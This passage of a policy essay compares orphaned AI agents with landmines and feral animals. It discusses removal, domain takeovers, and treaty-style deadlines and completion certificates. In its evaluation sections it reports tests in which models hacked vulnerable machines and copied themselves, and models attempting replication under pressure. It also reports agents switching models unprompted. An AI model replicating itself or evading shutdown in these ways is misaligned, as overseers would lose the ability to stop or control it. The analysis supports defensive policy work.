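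The hosts shut down about 1,100 copies over the year in the first case and about 2,400 in the second. An agency that published only its removals would look more than twice as successful in the year it was losing. The number of mines destroyed is a reasonable measure of progress where nobody is laying more, but the number of agents shut down means little without an estimate of how many remain.

The model assumes that removals grow with the number of copies, but a small office can handle only so many cases. Suppose it can shut down 150 copies a month, and copying adds 10 percent a month. Above 1,500 copies, copying adds more than the office can remove, so an office that starts late may never catch up. People die when mine clearance starts late, but the number of mines does not grow during the delay.

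The model also fits some orphans badly, because many of them do not descend from other orphans. The student who forgot an agent on a rented server added one to the total however many were already running. If people abandon 100 agents a month and hosts remove 10 percent of the total, the number settles where the two balance:

100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 agents

Today's abandoned agents are probably closer to this case. Clean-up never finishes, but their number does not grow without limit, and halving the rate at which people abandon agents halves the total. Leases and expiring credentials lower that rate without anyone having to find the agents.

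Conficker, a worm that copied itself onto millions of Windows computers from late 2008, shows how slowly abandoned copies can disappear. Security companies took over the addresses it contacted for orders, and its makers abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) found it still on nearly a million machines six years later. National centres that helped people clean their computers had no visible effect, and the worm seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without operators was not worth acting on.

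### One signature for thousands of copies

Copying also helps the people removing the agents, because identical copies share a signature, a pattern that software can recognise. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one letter of a file changes its hash completely. An investigator who has examined one copy can publish its hash, and every host can then search its own machines for other copies.

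Mines of one type also look alike, but recognising the thousandth PMD-6 does not save a deminer any digging. With software, both finding and removing get cheaper as the number of copies grows. The earlier example put the cost of tracing and closing one abandoned agent at $150. Suppose instead that 2,000 orphans are identical, that analysing one costs $20,000, and that removing each by remote command costs $1:

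($20,000 + 2,000 × $1) ÷ 2,000 = $11 per agent

Sometimes a single shared weakness can be used to stop every copy. The WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in May 2017, tried to contact a particular web address before it did anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for about $10, and the outbreak subsided within hours. PlugX's delete command worked in a similar way, because every copy carried it out.

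A signature identifies the product but doesn't show whether a particular copy has an owner. A deminer can destroy every PMD-6 mine in a field, but the hash of one forgotten OpenClaw agent may match thousands that people use every day. Shutting down every copy with one command makes sense if they all had the same owner, such as a bankrupt company, or if a flaw makes every copy dangerous. Otherwise, the matches only give the host a list of customers to contact.

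### Copies that a single command misses

Within days of Hutchins's discovery, other versions of WannaCry appeared without the check. An agent's copies can diverge even if nobody is trying to evade removal. Each copy keeps its memory and instructions in files that change as it works, so only the program files still match, and only until one copy is updated. Investigators can use looser signatures, such as the addresses an agent contacts, but these also match more unrelated programs.

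An agent may even switch to a different model. The testing lab Irregular observed agents doing this without a human telling them to, according to Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. A model company that had agreed to refuse a certain agent might then see the agent's requests stop and wrongly conclude that the agent had shut down. Hu and Fangting write that Spore.fun's agents came to differ in ideology merely through exposure to social media.

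A command also misses any copy that is offline when the command goes out, on a laptop in a drawer or in a backup. Suppose a clean-up removes 990 of 1,000 copies, then stops, and the remaining ten come back online and multiply by 20 percent a month:

10 × 1.20²⁵ ≈ 954 copies

If deminers miss ten mines out of 1,000, ten people may die, but the number of mines left will not grow. Abandoned AI agents that survive a shutdown can copy themselves and undo nearly all the work in about two years.

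Such copies could persist on small household devices, because people rarely update those devices. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, as KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports. The company said that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

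### Open weights cannot be recalled

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. It can delete the download page, but not the copies other people have saved, and those copies work without any credential the company could revoke. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says people can strip out an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. It estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. An agent built on open weights can therefore do most of what one built on the best closed models could do a year earlier.

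Once a model's weights are published, nobody can stop an abandoned agent by withdrawing its model. The agent still needs a host and, for most harmful purposes, credentials, so hosts, banks and email providers keep the same powers over it as before.

### What tests have measured

Evaluations of self-replication ask whether an AI system can make a separate, working copy of itself. The results below all come from test settings.

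*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported the first complete replication and argued that existing systems had already crossed a red line. Eleven of the study's 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of replication and persistence, tested eight models, which succeeded in 65 percent of model-task pairings.

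The British institute AISI measured the separate skills that replication requires. In its first results, in 2025, it judged that five leading models did not pose a credible threat. They could rent cloud computers but struggled with the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of its tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing than at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. Obtaining money and computing matters most for an ordinary abandoned agent, because an agent that can do both does not stop when its prepaid balance runs out.

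*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence, including breaking into the machine that would hold the copy. The table gives the share of runs that produced a working copy, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
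| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Neither it nor the other models hosted on their makers' servers copied themselves, because their weights stay on those servers. They installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weights model, instead. A smaller Qwen model copied its own weights in 33 percent of runs. The Qwen results matter more for abandoned agents, because no model company can cut off a copy that has its own weights. The largest Qwen model copied itself in 19 percent of first attempts, and its copies made further copies in 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third.

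The test machines were deliberately easy to break into and had no defences. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The rise between model generations is harder to dismiss, since every model faced the same easy targets.

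Later tests had similar results. Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a prototype worm, built by university researchers, that runs open-weights models on the machines it takes over. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), five flagship models and two open-weights ones each wrote a small new language model that replicated inside a test box, as did its offspring. None of the eighteen smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded.

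These results show how often a copy succeeds when a model tries to make one. They do not give a value for g, because an abandoned agent may never try. Air and colleagues separate whether a model tries from whether it succeeds, and cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when put under operational pressure. An orphan whose money is running out might be under similar pressure, but nobody has yet measured what orphans do in that situation.

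### What has happened outside tests

By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, and thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Anthropic has since disclosed cases in which Claude exploited weak passwords and unprotected systems, which the company blamed on a misconfigured test. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic said Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of these cases.

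Spore.fun's wallet-funded agents reproduced in the open because their developers designed them to. All thirteen descendants had shut down by May 2025. In the model's terms, removal, here by bankruptcy, was faster than copying. These agents ran on older AI models, so their failure is weak evidence about what agents on newer ones would do. People still seem to make most copies, by downloading an agent or restoring a backup.

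If an agent did begin to spread, the usual order of work would have to change. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) points out that shutting down one infected computer is not enough once working copies exist elsewhere. The administrator who closed the analyst's agent watched for a returning copy last. With a replicating agent, the search for copies has to come first, and all the copies found should be shut down together so that none has time to make more.

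### Repairing agents from afar

A developer can add a timer to an abandoned agent that still checks for updates, whereas deminers cannot add one to a mine already in the ground. One release could fix a security flaw, lower a spending limit or add a lease in every copy that installs it, including copies whose owners have died.

Developers sometimes repair products they no longer support. Microsoft published a fix for Windows XP during the WannaCry outbreak, three years after ending support, because so many people still used it. An old agent needs such repairs more than an old operating system does, because the agent acts on its own and may hold credentials for a bank or a mailbox.

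Updates can also do damage on the same scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A faulty update to abandoned agents could go unreported because nobody is watching them. Developers usually reduce the risk by updating a few machines first. With abandoned agents, they would need to check those machines from outside, for example by seeing whether each agent still sends its usual messages.

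A developer that is closing down can use this channel one last time. The start-up behind the dentists' booking agent could send a final update that tells each dentist about the closure, asks a person to confirm that the agent should continue, and stops it after 90 days if nobody does. The update should also make the agent stop checking for further updates, because otherwise it will accept them from whoever next controls the address.

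### Taking over abandoned software

People rent domain names by the year, and anyone can register a name once its rental lapses. Software that still contacts the name then reaches the new holder. Sekoia took over PlugX in a similar way, although that malware contacted an IP address instead of a domain name.

In 2024 the security company watchTowr paid $20 for an expired domain name that had once served the official directory of .mobi websites. The directory had moved, but many programs still had the old address built in. Within six days, more than 135,000 systems had sent about 2.5 million queries to the old address. At least one company that issues security certificates relied on answers from that address to decide who owned a website, so a criminal could have used the name to impersonate other people's sites.

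In January 2025 watchTowr reported a second experiment, on backdoors, the hidden programs that let intruders return to a hacked computer. It registered more than 40 expired domains that old backdoors still contacted, and received connections from over 4,000 live backdoors, some of them on government and university systems. The hackers had abandoned these backdoors, but anyone else could have used them by registering the domains. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation, agreed to look after the domains.

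In a third experiment, watchTowr used abandoned Amazon storage addresses instead of domain names. It found about 150 that software projects and companies had once used to distribute files, and registered them again for a little over $400 in all. In two months they received more than eight million requests, including requests for software updates and ready-to-run programs. watchTowr could have answered each request with its own program.

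An attacker can also take over a programmer's account by buying an expired domain name. Zahan and colleagues, in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2022), examined the main public library of JavaScript code. They found 2,818 maintainers whose email addresses were on expired domains, which would have let an attacker take over 8,494 packages by resetting passwords. That year an attacker used this method on ctx, a small Python package that its author had not changed since 2014, and released a version that stole credentials. People and automated systems downloaded that version roughly 27,000 times before Python's package library removed it.

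These figures count requests and computers, not agents, and they show opportunities for crime more than actual crimes. But an agent gives an intruder more than most abandoned software does. Suppose the booking start-up's domain lapses and a stranger registers it for $20. Every installed copy then requests updates from the stranger's server, and whatever the stranger sends back can read patients' appointments and write to patients in the dentist's name. Armed groups dig up old mines and shells to reuse the explosive, but they risk their lives for each one, whereas the stranger gains access to every dentist's copy at once.

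Digital signatures close most of this gap. If each copy installs only updates signed by the start-up, a new holder of the domain can receive requests, but the copies will reject its updates. This also prevents a well-meaning rescuer from repairing the agent. If the start-up destroys its signing key when it closes, nobody can update the copies. If a bankruptcy trustee sells the key with the other assets, the buyer can do whatever the start-up could. The best arrangement is probably for a custodian such as Shadowserver to hold the domain and the key, with authority to send only security repairs and shutdown notices.

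Library operators can also check for expired domain names. PyPI, the Python package library, began doing this for its users' email domains in 2025, and by August it had stopped trusting more than 1,800 addresses.

Some takeovers need no trick because the owner willingly hands over control. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, a JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week, no longer had time for it and gave control to a volunteer who had offered to help. The new maintainer added code that stole cryptocurrency. The heir proposal described earlier could fail in the same way, because an heir who willingly accepts an agent may be the person who most wants to misuse it.

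### Feral animals

Animals are the main alternative to mines as a comparison for abandoned agents. Hu and Fangting call these agents "feral", meaning that they keep the abilities people gave them but no longer have anyone responsible for them. Hu and Fangting also point out that feral animals develop in new directions under new pressures rather than returning to the form of their wild ancestors, and that these animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because something is wrong with them. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

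An abandoned agent may do harm while working exactly as designed. A trading agent that has lost its owner and keeps whatever methods earn money could turn to fraud without any fault in its program. A mine, by contrast, does the same thing after forty years as on its first day, or does nothing.

Hu and Fangting take four policies from wildlife law. Anti-abandonment rules keep a named person attached to each agent, as their heir proposal does. Capture gives an ownerless agent to whoever takes control of it, as hunters acquire wild animals. If an agent can't be shut down, quarantine has exchanges and payment services refuse to deal with it. Protected status would spare agents that people value, as American law protects wild horses.

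watchTowr's experiments make it look dangerous to let the first person who seizes an ownerless agent become its owner. Such a rule would reward the stranger who bought the booking company's domain. Unlike a hunter who catches a wild pig, someone who captures an agent may also get working credentials for other people's accounts. If the law allowed capture at all, it would have to require those credentials to be cancelled first.

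They also name two limits to the comparison. The state can kill an animal as a last resort, but they argue that nobody can kill an agent on a blockchain. They add that a single agent that cannot die is enough to create the problem. The first limit is narrower than it sounds, because somebody can still switch off the machines that run the model, as with Spore.fun's agents.

### Burmese pythons

Stone and Stone start with the example of Burmese pythons, probably descended from released pets, which have spread through the Florida Everglades and wiped out most of the small mammals in parts of it. Stone and Stone write about machines that act physically, such as driverless taxis and delivery robots, but most of their proposals would also work for software. They leave out abandoned military equipment "similar to landmines" because they expect the rules of war to cover it.

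They propose licences for inventors, each design, manufacturers and owners of high-risk machines, and a tag on each machine. They would consider making it a crime to release a dangerous machine. Some machines would need a kill switch or a feature that stops them replicating once abandoned, and they compare this feature to sterilising an animal. In the copying model, sterilisation sets g to zero, so even slow removal succeeds.

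Their test for abandonment is the most useful part for agents. A regulator would ask the registered owner to show control of the machine, for example by giving it an instruction to carry out within a set time. The check could be yearly for a harmless machine and continuous for a dangerous one. If a person has to respond, as with a lease, the check would show whether anybody is still there, which an internet scan cannot do.

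Florida pays selected python hunters an hourly wage, plus $50 for a snake longer than four feet, more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest. Stone and Stone would fund similar bounties from the licence fee. The fee would depend on how hard the machine would be to find and destroy, and an owner who disposed of the machine properly would get back some or all of the fee. This resembles the bond described earlier, except that the money would go to a hunter instead of the government.

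Bounties for software would fail badly if they were paid for each copy. If the bounty were $50 an agent, a hunter could make 1,000 copies for a few dollars, report them all and claim $50,000. People can also raise pythons to collect a bounty, but that is slower. It would be safer to pay only the first person to report each new signature and to leave removal to hosts. Leaving removal to hosts would also keep hunters from breaking into other people's computers.

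| | Mines | Feral animals and pythons | Orphaned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps them going | Nothing, once laid | Food | Money, computing and access |
| What adds to the number | Somebody lays more | Breeding | Copying and new abandonment |
| How they change | Decay | Evolution over generations | Updates, new models, growing memory |
| What one action removes | One mine | One animal or nest | Sometimes every identical copy |
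| Who may want to keep them | Almost nobody | Some owners and campaigners | Users who depend on them |

Animals are a better comparison than landmines for the first three rows, and for the way most orphaned agents begin, with an ordinary owner who loses interest. They are also a better guide to disputes over whether to remove an agent, since people campaign to protect wild horses but not minefields. Stone and Stone want rules on how to terminate a machine only to protect the public, but they expect ethicists to argue for others.

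Software makes it possible to shut down many agents with one remote command, as in the fourth row, and neither comparison accounts for this. Hunters in the Everglades have to remove pythons individually, and deminers have to work on site. A policy that took either comparison literally would pay people to chase agents one at a time.

Florida's pythons are a poor guide to who should be responsible for cleanup. Nobody can identify the pet owners who probably released the first snakes before 1985, and Florida pays its hunters by choice. Under mine law, a specific state must clear the mines even if the army that laid them is gone.

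## Deadlines, proof of completion and compliance

Article 5 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires the state that holds mined land to clear it within ten years of the date the treaty takes effect for that state. Most members that reported mined land have needed longer, and the treaty has no penalty for missing the deadline. A law on abandoned AI agents would also need a deadline, along with some way to check a company's claim that it has shut down its agents.

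### Ten years, then more time

A state that expects to miss its deadline can ask the other members for up to ten more years. Article 5(4), in the United Nations text, requires the state to give the length of the extension, the reasons for it, and its humanitarian, social, economic and environmental implications. The reasons must cover the progress of the national demining programme, the money and equipment available, and any obstacles to the work.

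The treaty's members decide on extension requests by a majority of those present and voting, at their regular meeting or at a review conference. The treaty sets no limit on renewals, but each new request must describe the work done during the last extension. Cambodia's first deadline was 1 January 2010. In December 2025 the members unanimously gave it a third extension, to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025).

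Refusing a state's request to extend its clearance deadline would achieve little, because the state would be in breach and its mines would still be in the ground. The work plan submitted with the request matters more than the permission. Landmine Monitor reports that by October 2025, thirteen states had requested extensions that year, and all but Argentina had attached a work plan covering several years. Argentina still has a deadline only because it claims the Falkland Islands, where the United Kingdom finished clearance in 2020.

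### Who has finished

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 5*, a page on the treaty's official website, lists 63 members that have reported mined areas, with their deadlines. By the end of 2025, 31 had finished. Croatia became the 32nd in March 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Counting Croatia as finished, the list divides like this:

| | Finished | Still clearing |
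|---|---|---|
| Never had an extension | 21 | 2 |
| At least one extension | 11 | 29 |

Fifteen of the 21 states in the first row had finished by the end of 2009. The two that are still clearing without an extension, Palestine and Sri Lanka, joined late and have until 2028. Progress later slowed sharply, and only five states finished between mid-2014 and late 2025, although members had set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025. Landmine Monitor reports that 26 of the 32 states with open deadlines had been at work for 20 years or more.

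The extension rule is probably not the main cause of delays, since the states that needed more time tended to have more mines, less money or a war. But some very small clearance jobs also take years. Niger has 0.18 square kilometres left to clear, about 25 football pitches, next to a military post in the Sahara. That area has not changed since 2020, and in 2024 Niger made its fifth extension request, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Niger received little or no foreign help that year.

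UN News names seven members with "massive" contamination: Afghanistan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Iraq, Türkiye and Ukraine. Iraq reported 1,312 square kilometres of ordinary minefields at the end of 2024, and Türkiye reported 220, mostly along its borders. Ethiopia cut its estimate from 726 square kilometres to 125 within about a year, mainly by assessing more realistically where the mines are. In April 2025 Ukraine listed 105,877 square kilometres of land suspected of containing mines, most of which probably has none.

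Clearance of cluster munitions is running late too. According to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), no member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions was on track to finish by September 2026, though nine could finish by 2031 with enough money.

### What "finished" means

The treaty requires states to clear areas where anti-personnel mines are known or suspected. It doesn't require them to promise that their country has no mines, which nobody can do. In 2006 the members agreed on model wording for a declaration of completion, in which a state declares that it has cleared every such area and promises to report, fence off and clear any it discovers later.

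Several practical standards support that declaration.

Deminers search to a depth set by the national authority, often 13 centimetres, which is about as deep as a metal detector reliably finds a small mine. If a flood has buried a mine under half a metre of silt, the land can meet the clearance standard with the mine still in it.

Under the "all reasonable effort" standard, the authority can stop looking when more work would require far more resources than the likely results would justify. This is a judgement, so the authority has to write down its criteria beforehand, because otherwise whatever the budget allowed tends to be treated as reasonable.

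After a team clears an area, inspectors from outside the team search a sample of it again. If they find a mine, the team usually has to clear the whole area again.

**Handover.** The landowner or village gets a signed record of the boundaries, the depth and the method.

**A lasting capacity.** The police or the army keep a disposal team and a phone number for whatever turns up afterwards.

Shutting down an agent could follow the standards for landmine clearance fairly closely, except for depth. The nearest equivalent to depth is the range of places the administrator has to search, such as live servers, stopped machines, backups and staff laptops. The administrator should set this range before the search and record it on the certificate, as is done with depth.

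### Croatia and Mozambique

Croatia's war ended in 1995. The authorities at first suspected that about 13,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the country, was mined, but surveys ruled out most of that area much sooner than deminers could have searched it. The clearance deadline moved from 2009 to 2019 and then to 1 March 2026. The interior minister announced the end of clearance two days before the final deadline. MAG describes the country as free of all "known" landmine contamination. A mine found later would not make the declaration false. The interior ministry absorbed the national demining centre in 2019 and also runs the police, so the ministry that handled the clearance will also handle reports of any mines found later.

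Mozambique declared its mine clearance complete on 17 September 2015, nearly nine months after its extended deadline and 23 years after its civil war ended. Teams had gone through the country district by district, asking each community about mines before moving on. Mozambique has since reported four small suspected areas in Inhambane province, totalling 1,881 square metres, which were under water and would have to wait until the water receded. People still find single mines and shells, but these finds are minor compared with the clearance, and a standing disposal team can deal with them.

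Other declarations of completion have been less reliable. According to ICBL-CMC, Mauritania declared all its known mined land clear in 2018, then found more, and reported 22 square kilometres of mined land at the end of 2024. Guinea-Bissau declared completion in 2012 and reported previously unknown mined areas nine years later. Both went back on the list with new deadlines. Algeria treats the contamination it found after declaring completion as residual and has no current deadline, according to Mine Action Review.

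Algeria's reading is reasonable for a stray mine but too lenient for a minefield. A rule for agents should therefore set in advance how many copies must be found later to reopen the case. One forgotten test copy might need only a note in the file, while 50 running copies would mean that the company had not searched properly.

### What an empty search proves

Suppose a share p of all the plots in a district holds mines, and inspectors search n plots chosen at random. If every search is reliable, then:

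Chance of finding nothing = (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask which values of p would make an empty result very unlikely, with a chance below 5 percent. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a simple approximation, often called the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If inspectors search 300 plots and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of plots are mined. In a district of 20,000 plots, about 200 could still be mined.

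Unreliable searches weaken the bound. If searches detect only 60 percent of the mined plots they cover, 300 searches are equivalent to 180 perfect ones, and the bound rises to 1.7 percent.

A sample also cannot show that nothing is left. If only one of the 20,000 plots holds a mine, inspectors need to search 19,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Deminers therefore use sampling mostly to check the quality of clearance and rely on surveys to decide where to clear. Surveyors start where mines are most likely, so finding none there is stronger evidence than the formula suggests, though nobody can say exactly how much stronger.

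### Why agents are harder to sample

A random sample needs a list to draw from. A surveyor can number every plot in a district, but nobody has a list of all the servers, laptops and backups where an agent might be.

Sampling also requires access to every machine selected. An investigator who picks 300 machines has to ask 300 owners, and those who answer will mostly be the ones who look after their machines. An orphaned agent's owner is dead, bankrupt or not reading email. If nobody who replies has a copy, there could still be copies on the machines of owners who didn't reply.

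Copies also cluster. One company may have installed 500 of them from the same disk image, and a sample spread over the whole internet would probably miss that company.

Copies may be rare as well. Suppose there are 100 million rented servers, and investigators check 300,000 at random without finding the agent:

3 ÷ 300,000 × 100,000,000 = 1,000 servers

After 300,000 searches, each with its own permission or court order, up to 1,000 servers could still be running it.

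Sampling works better inside one host or company, where there is a full list of machines and the right to inspect them. But software checks then take little effort, so the company can usually check every machine instead of sampling.

### Conficker's long remainder

Conficker, the worm described earlier, is the best-measured case of a program that outlasted its makers' interest in it. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it exploited, so it spread through computers whose owners had not installed updates. Every day, each copy generated a new list of web addresses and checked some of them for instructions. Security companies computed the same lists and registered the addresses first, and counts of the copies come from the connections they received.

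The count was still nearly a million machines six years after the outbreak, and a 2019 estimate was about half a million. The methods differ, so the rate of decline is uncertain, but if the count halved every four years, it would take about 80 years to fall from a million to one.

The worm stays because it rarely bothers anyone. Many of the machines still infected are old, such as hospital equipment and factory controllers, and their owners cannot easily update or replace them.

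If a case had to stay open until the last copy was gone, the case of the Conficker worm would have stayed open for decades with little benefit. A better standard would close a case once reliable people control the internet addresses the copies contact, the number of remaining copies is public and falling, and owners who want help can get it. The remaining copies would then be treated as residual contamination, like the shells still occasionally found in French fields.

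Orphaned agents may leave no such count, because many of them contact only services that thousands of other programs also use. Even where copies do call a known address, silence is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a forgotten laptop is switched on in one month out of twenty:

Chance of no call in 12 months = 0.95¹² ≈ 54%

By the same rule of three, it takes 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 months of silence, or five years, to be 95 percent confident that the laptop is gone.

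### Showing that an agent is gone

No single kind of evidence would show that an agent has stopped everywhere.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A host checks all its machines | No copy runs there | Other hosts and private computers |
| Nobody tries the cancelled credentials | No active copy is using them | Copies with other credentials |
| Silence at the update address | No copy that still checks is online | Copies that never check, or are off |
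| A search for the program's signature | Identical copies are rare on those networks | Altered copies and networks that refuse |
| Every known customer confirms removal | The customer list is clear | Copies the developer never knew about |

How much an owner can prove depends on how the agent spread. The firm with the invoice agent can come close to proof, because it ran one copy and one test copy, both on machines it rents. The booking start-up can report how many of the dentists on its list confirmed. For the student's open-source agent, the most anyone could honestly claim is that no copies have turned up recently.

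A certificate should therefore follow Croatia's wording and declare the agent free of *known* copies. It should list the places searched, the date, the number of copies found and the person to contact if another appears.

### A treaty without penalties

Under Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty, members can ask another member to clarify whether it is following the rules, and it must answer within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can take the matter to a meeting of members, where a majority can vote to send up to nine experts to the state for up to 14 days. The meeting can then ask the state to fix the problem by a certain date. The article does not provide for fines, sanctions or expulsion if the state ignores the request.

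Article 9 does require penalties, but for people. Each member must punish anyone under its jurisdiction who does what the treaty bans.

In the treaty's first 25 years, no meeting of its members sent a fact-finding mission. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still had stockpiled mines in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor. Eritrea last described its mined land in 2014 and missed a 2020 deadline, but the members later gave it until the end of 2027.

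The states granting extensions had reason to be patient, since a poor state that loses its extension may stop reporting. But a government that neither clears nor reports gets much the same treatment as one that is trying to comply.

### Five withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No member had left before. The five countries cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News. All are close to Russia, which never joined and has mined Ukraine heavily. Their governments argue that a ban that binds only the defender helps the attacker, and that mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make mines again.

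The critics can quote those countries' own militaries. According to ICBL-CMC, the Latvian general Leonīds Kalniņš said in January 2024 that mines were "not effective against mechanized infantry and heavily armed units" and warned that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, says that if these states use mines, clearing the land can take decades and casualties will continue long after the war.

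The governments can fairly reply that the threat looked worse by 2025 than when the officers made their remarks. Russian minefields had also helped to stall Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. But those minefields held many anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned, so the five states could have laid similar barriers against tanks without leaving. Leaving allows them to use mines to stop soldiers on foot from crossing and clearing a path. That has some military value, but civilians will suffer much of the harm if the mines stay after the fighting.

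None of the five states that left is among the 63 members that reported mined areas, so their departure has removed no clearance duty so far. It did undo part of the disarmament, because Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million stockpiled mines about a decade earlier.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then in an armed conflict, when the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. Global Rift reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

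Ukraine bases its legal argument on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says that it joined the ban relying on security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave in 1994, and that Russia's invasion destroyed them.

ICBL-CMC replies that the Vienna rule does not apply in armed conflict. That may be an overstatement, since the article ICBL-CMC cites only leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities begin. Its other points are harder to answer. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids use "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and blocks withdrawal in wartime, so its drafters clearly expected that members might be at war. The Swiss government also found the suspension incompatible with international law, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025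 report reveals worst ever violations*.

The argument has not changed what happens at the front. Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines, and nobody has a practical way to stop it.

### The states outside, and the balance

The United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. India, Pakistan, South Korea, Cuba, Egypt and Iran say they share its humanitarian aims but that their security needs prevent them from joining. Singapore voted for the 2024 United Nations resolution supporting the treaty but defended a state's right to acquire arms for self-defence. The resolution passed by 173 votes to 1, with Russia against and 14 abstentions.

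Despite these gaps, 94 members have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. At the 2025 clearance rate, deminers would need over 470 years to lift that many from the ground, though armies would never have laid them all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift, though MAG now counts at least 65 states and other areas with suspected or confirmed contamination.

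Members have complied much better with the duty to destroy stockpiles than with the duty to clear land. Two states are overdue in destroying their stockpiles, while 31 of the 63 that reported mined areas have not finished clearing them. A stockpile sits in a warehouse that the army controls, and soldiers can blow it up in a few months. Mines in the ground are scattered, badly recorded and expensive to remove.

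A company's abandoned agents on its own servers are like the stockpile, and a law could give it 30 days to shut them down. Copies on customers' machines are more like the minefields, so the law could allow a year for those and require a progress report. A single deadline would be either too long for the agents on the company's servers or impossible to meet for the copies on customers' machines.

### Deadlines for companies that may not last

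The Mine Ban Treaty's lack of penalties is less of a problem for abandoned AI agents, because a court can fine a company, freeze its accounts or ban its directors. A company also cannot withdraw from national law as Poland withdrew from the treaty, though it can move abroad.

A ten-year deadline would outlast many of the companies it applied to, because about half of new American businesses close within five years. States rarely disappear, and when they do, another state usually takes over the land and the duty to clear it. South Sudan became independent from Sudan on 9 July 2011, and its first clearance deadline was exactly ten years later. But the buyer of a failed company's assets can often acquire its software without taking on its debts.

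The wartime rule in Article 20 suggests a remedy, because it holds a state to its duty when leaving is most tempting. A similar law would stop a company from dissolving until it had closed its agents or found someone to take them. In Britain, the tax authority can already delay a company's dissolution by objecting if the company owes tax. An agent regulator could have the same right.

That would catch a company that closes in an orderly way. It would do less about a company with no money and no staff, because keeping it on the register would not shut down its agents. The bond or fund described earlier would have to pay for that work.

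Extensions should also come with conditions that discourage delay. Cambodia has good reasons to need 21 years more than the treaty first allowed, but a company that hasn't found its old agents after a year usually hasn't looked for them. A regulator could grant 90 days at a time, require a larger bond with each renewal, and have the host cut the agents' network connections in the meantime.

The lasting capacity to deal with later finds is the hardest part to copy. Someone who finds a mine in Mozambique in 2040 will almost certainly be able to report it to the Mozambican state, but if a copy of the booking agent turns up five years after the start-up dissolved, the contact on its certificate will no longer work. The certificate should therefore also name a public office or a custodian, and the company should have to hand over the signature, the shutdown instructions and the customer list before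 it closes.
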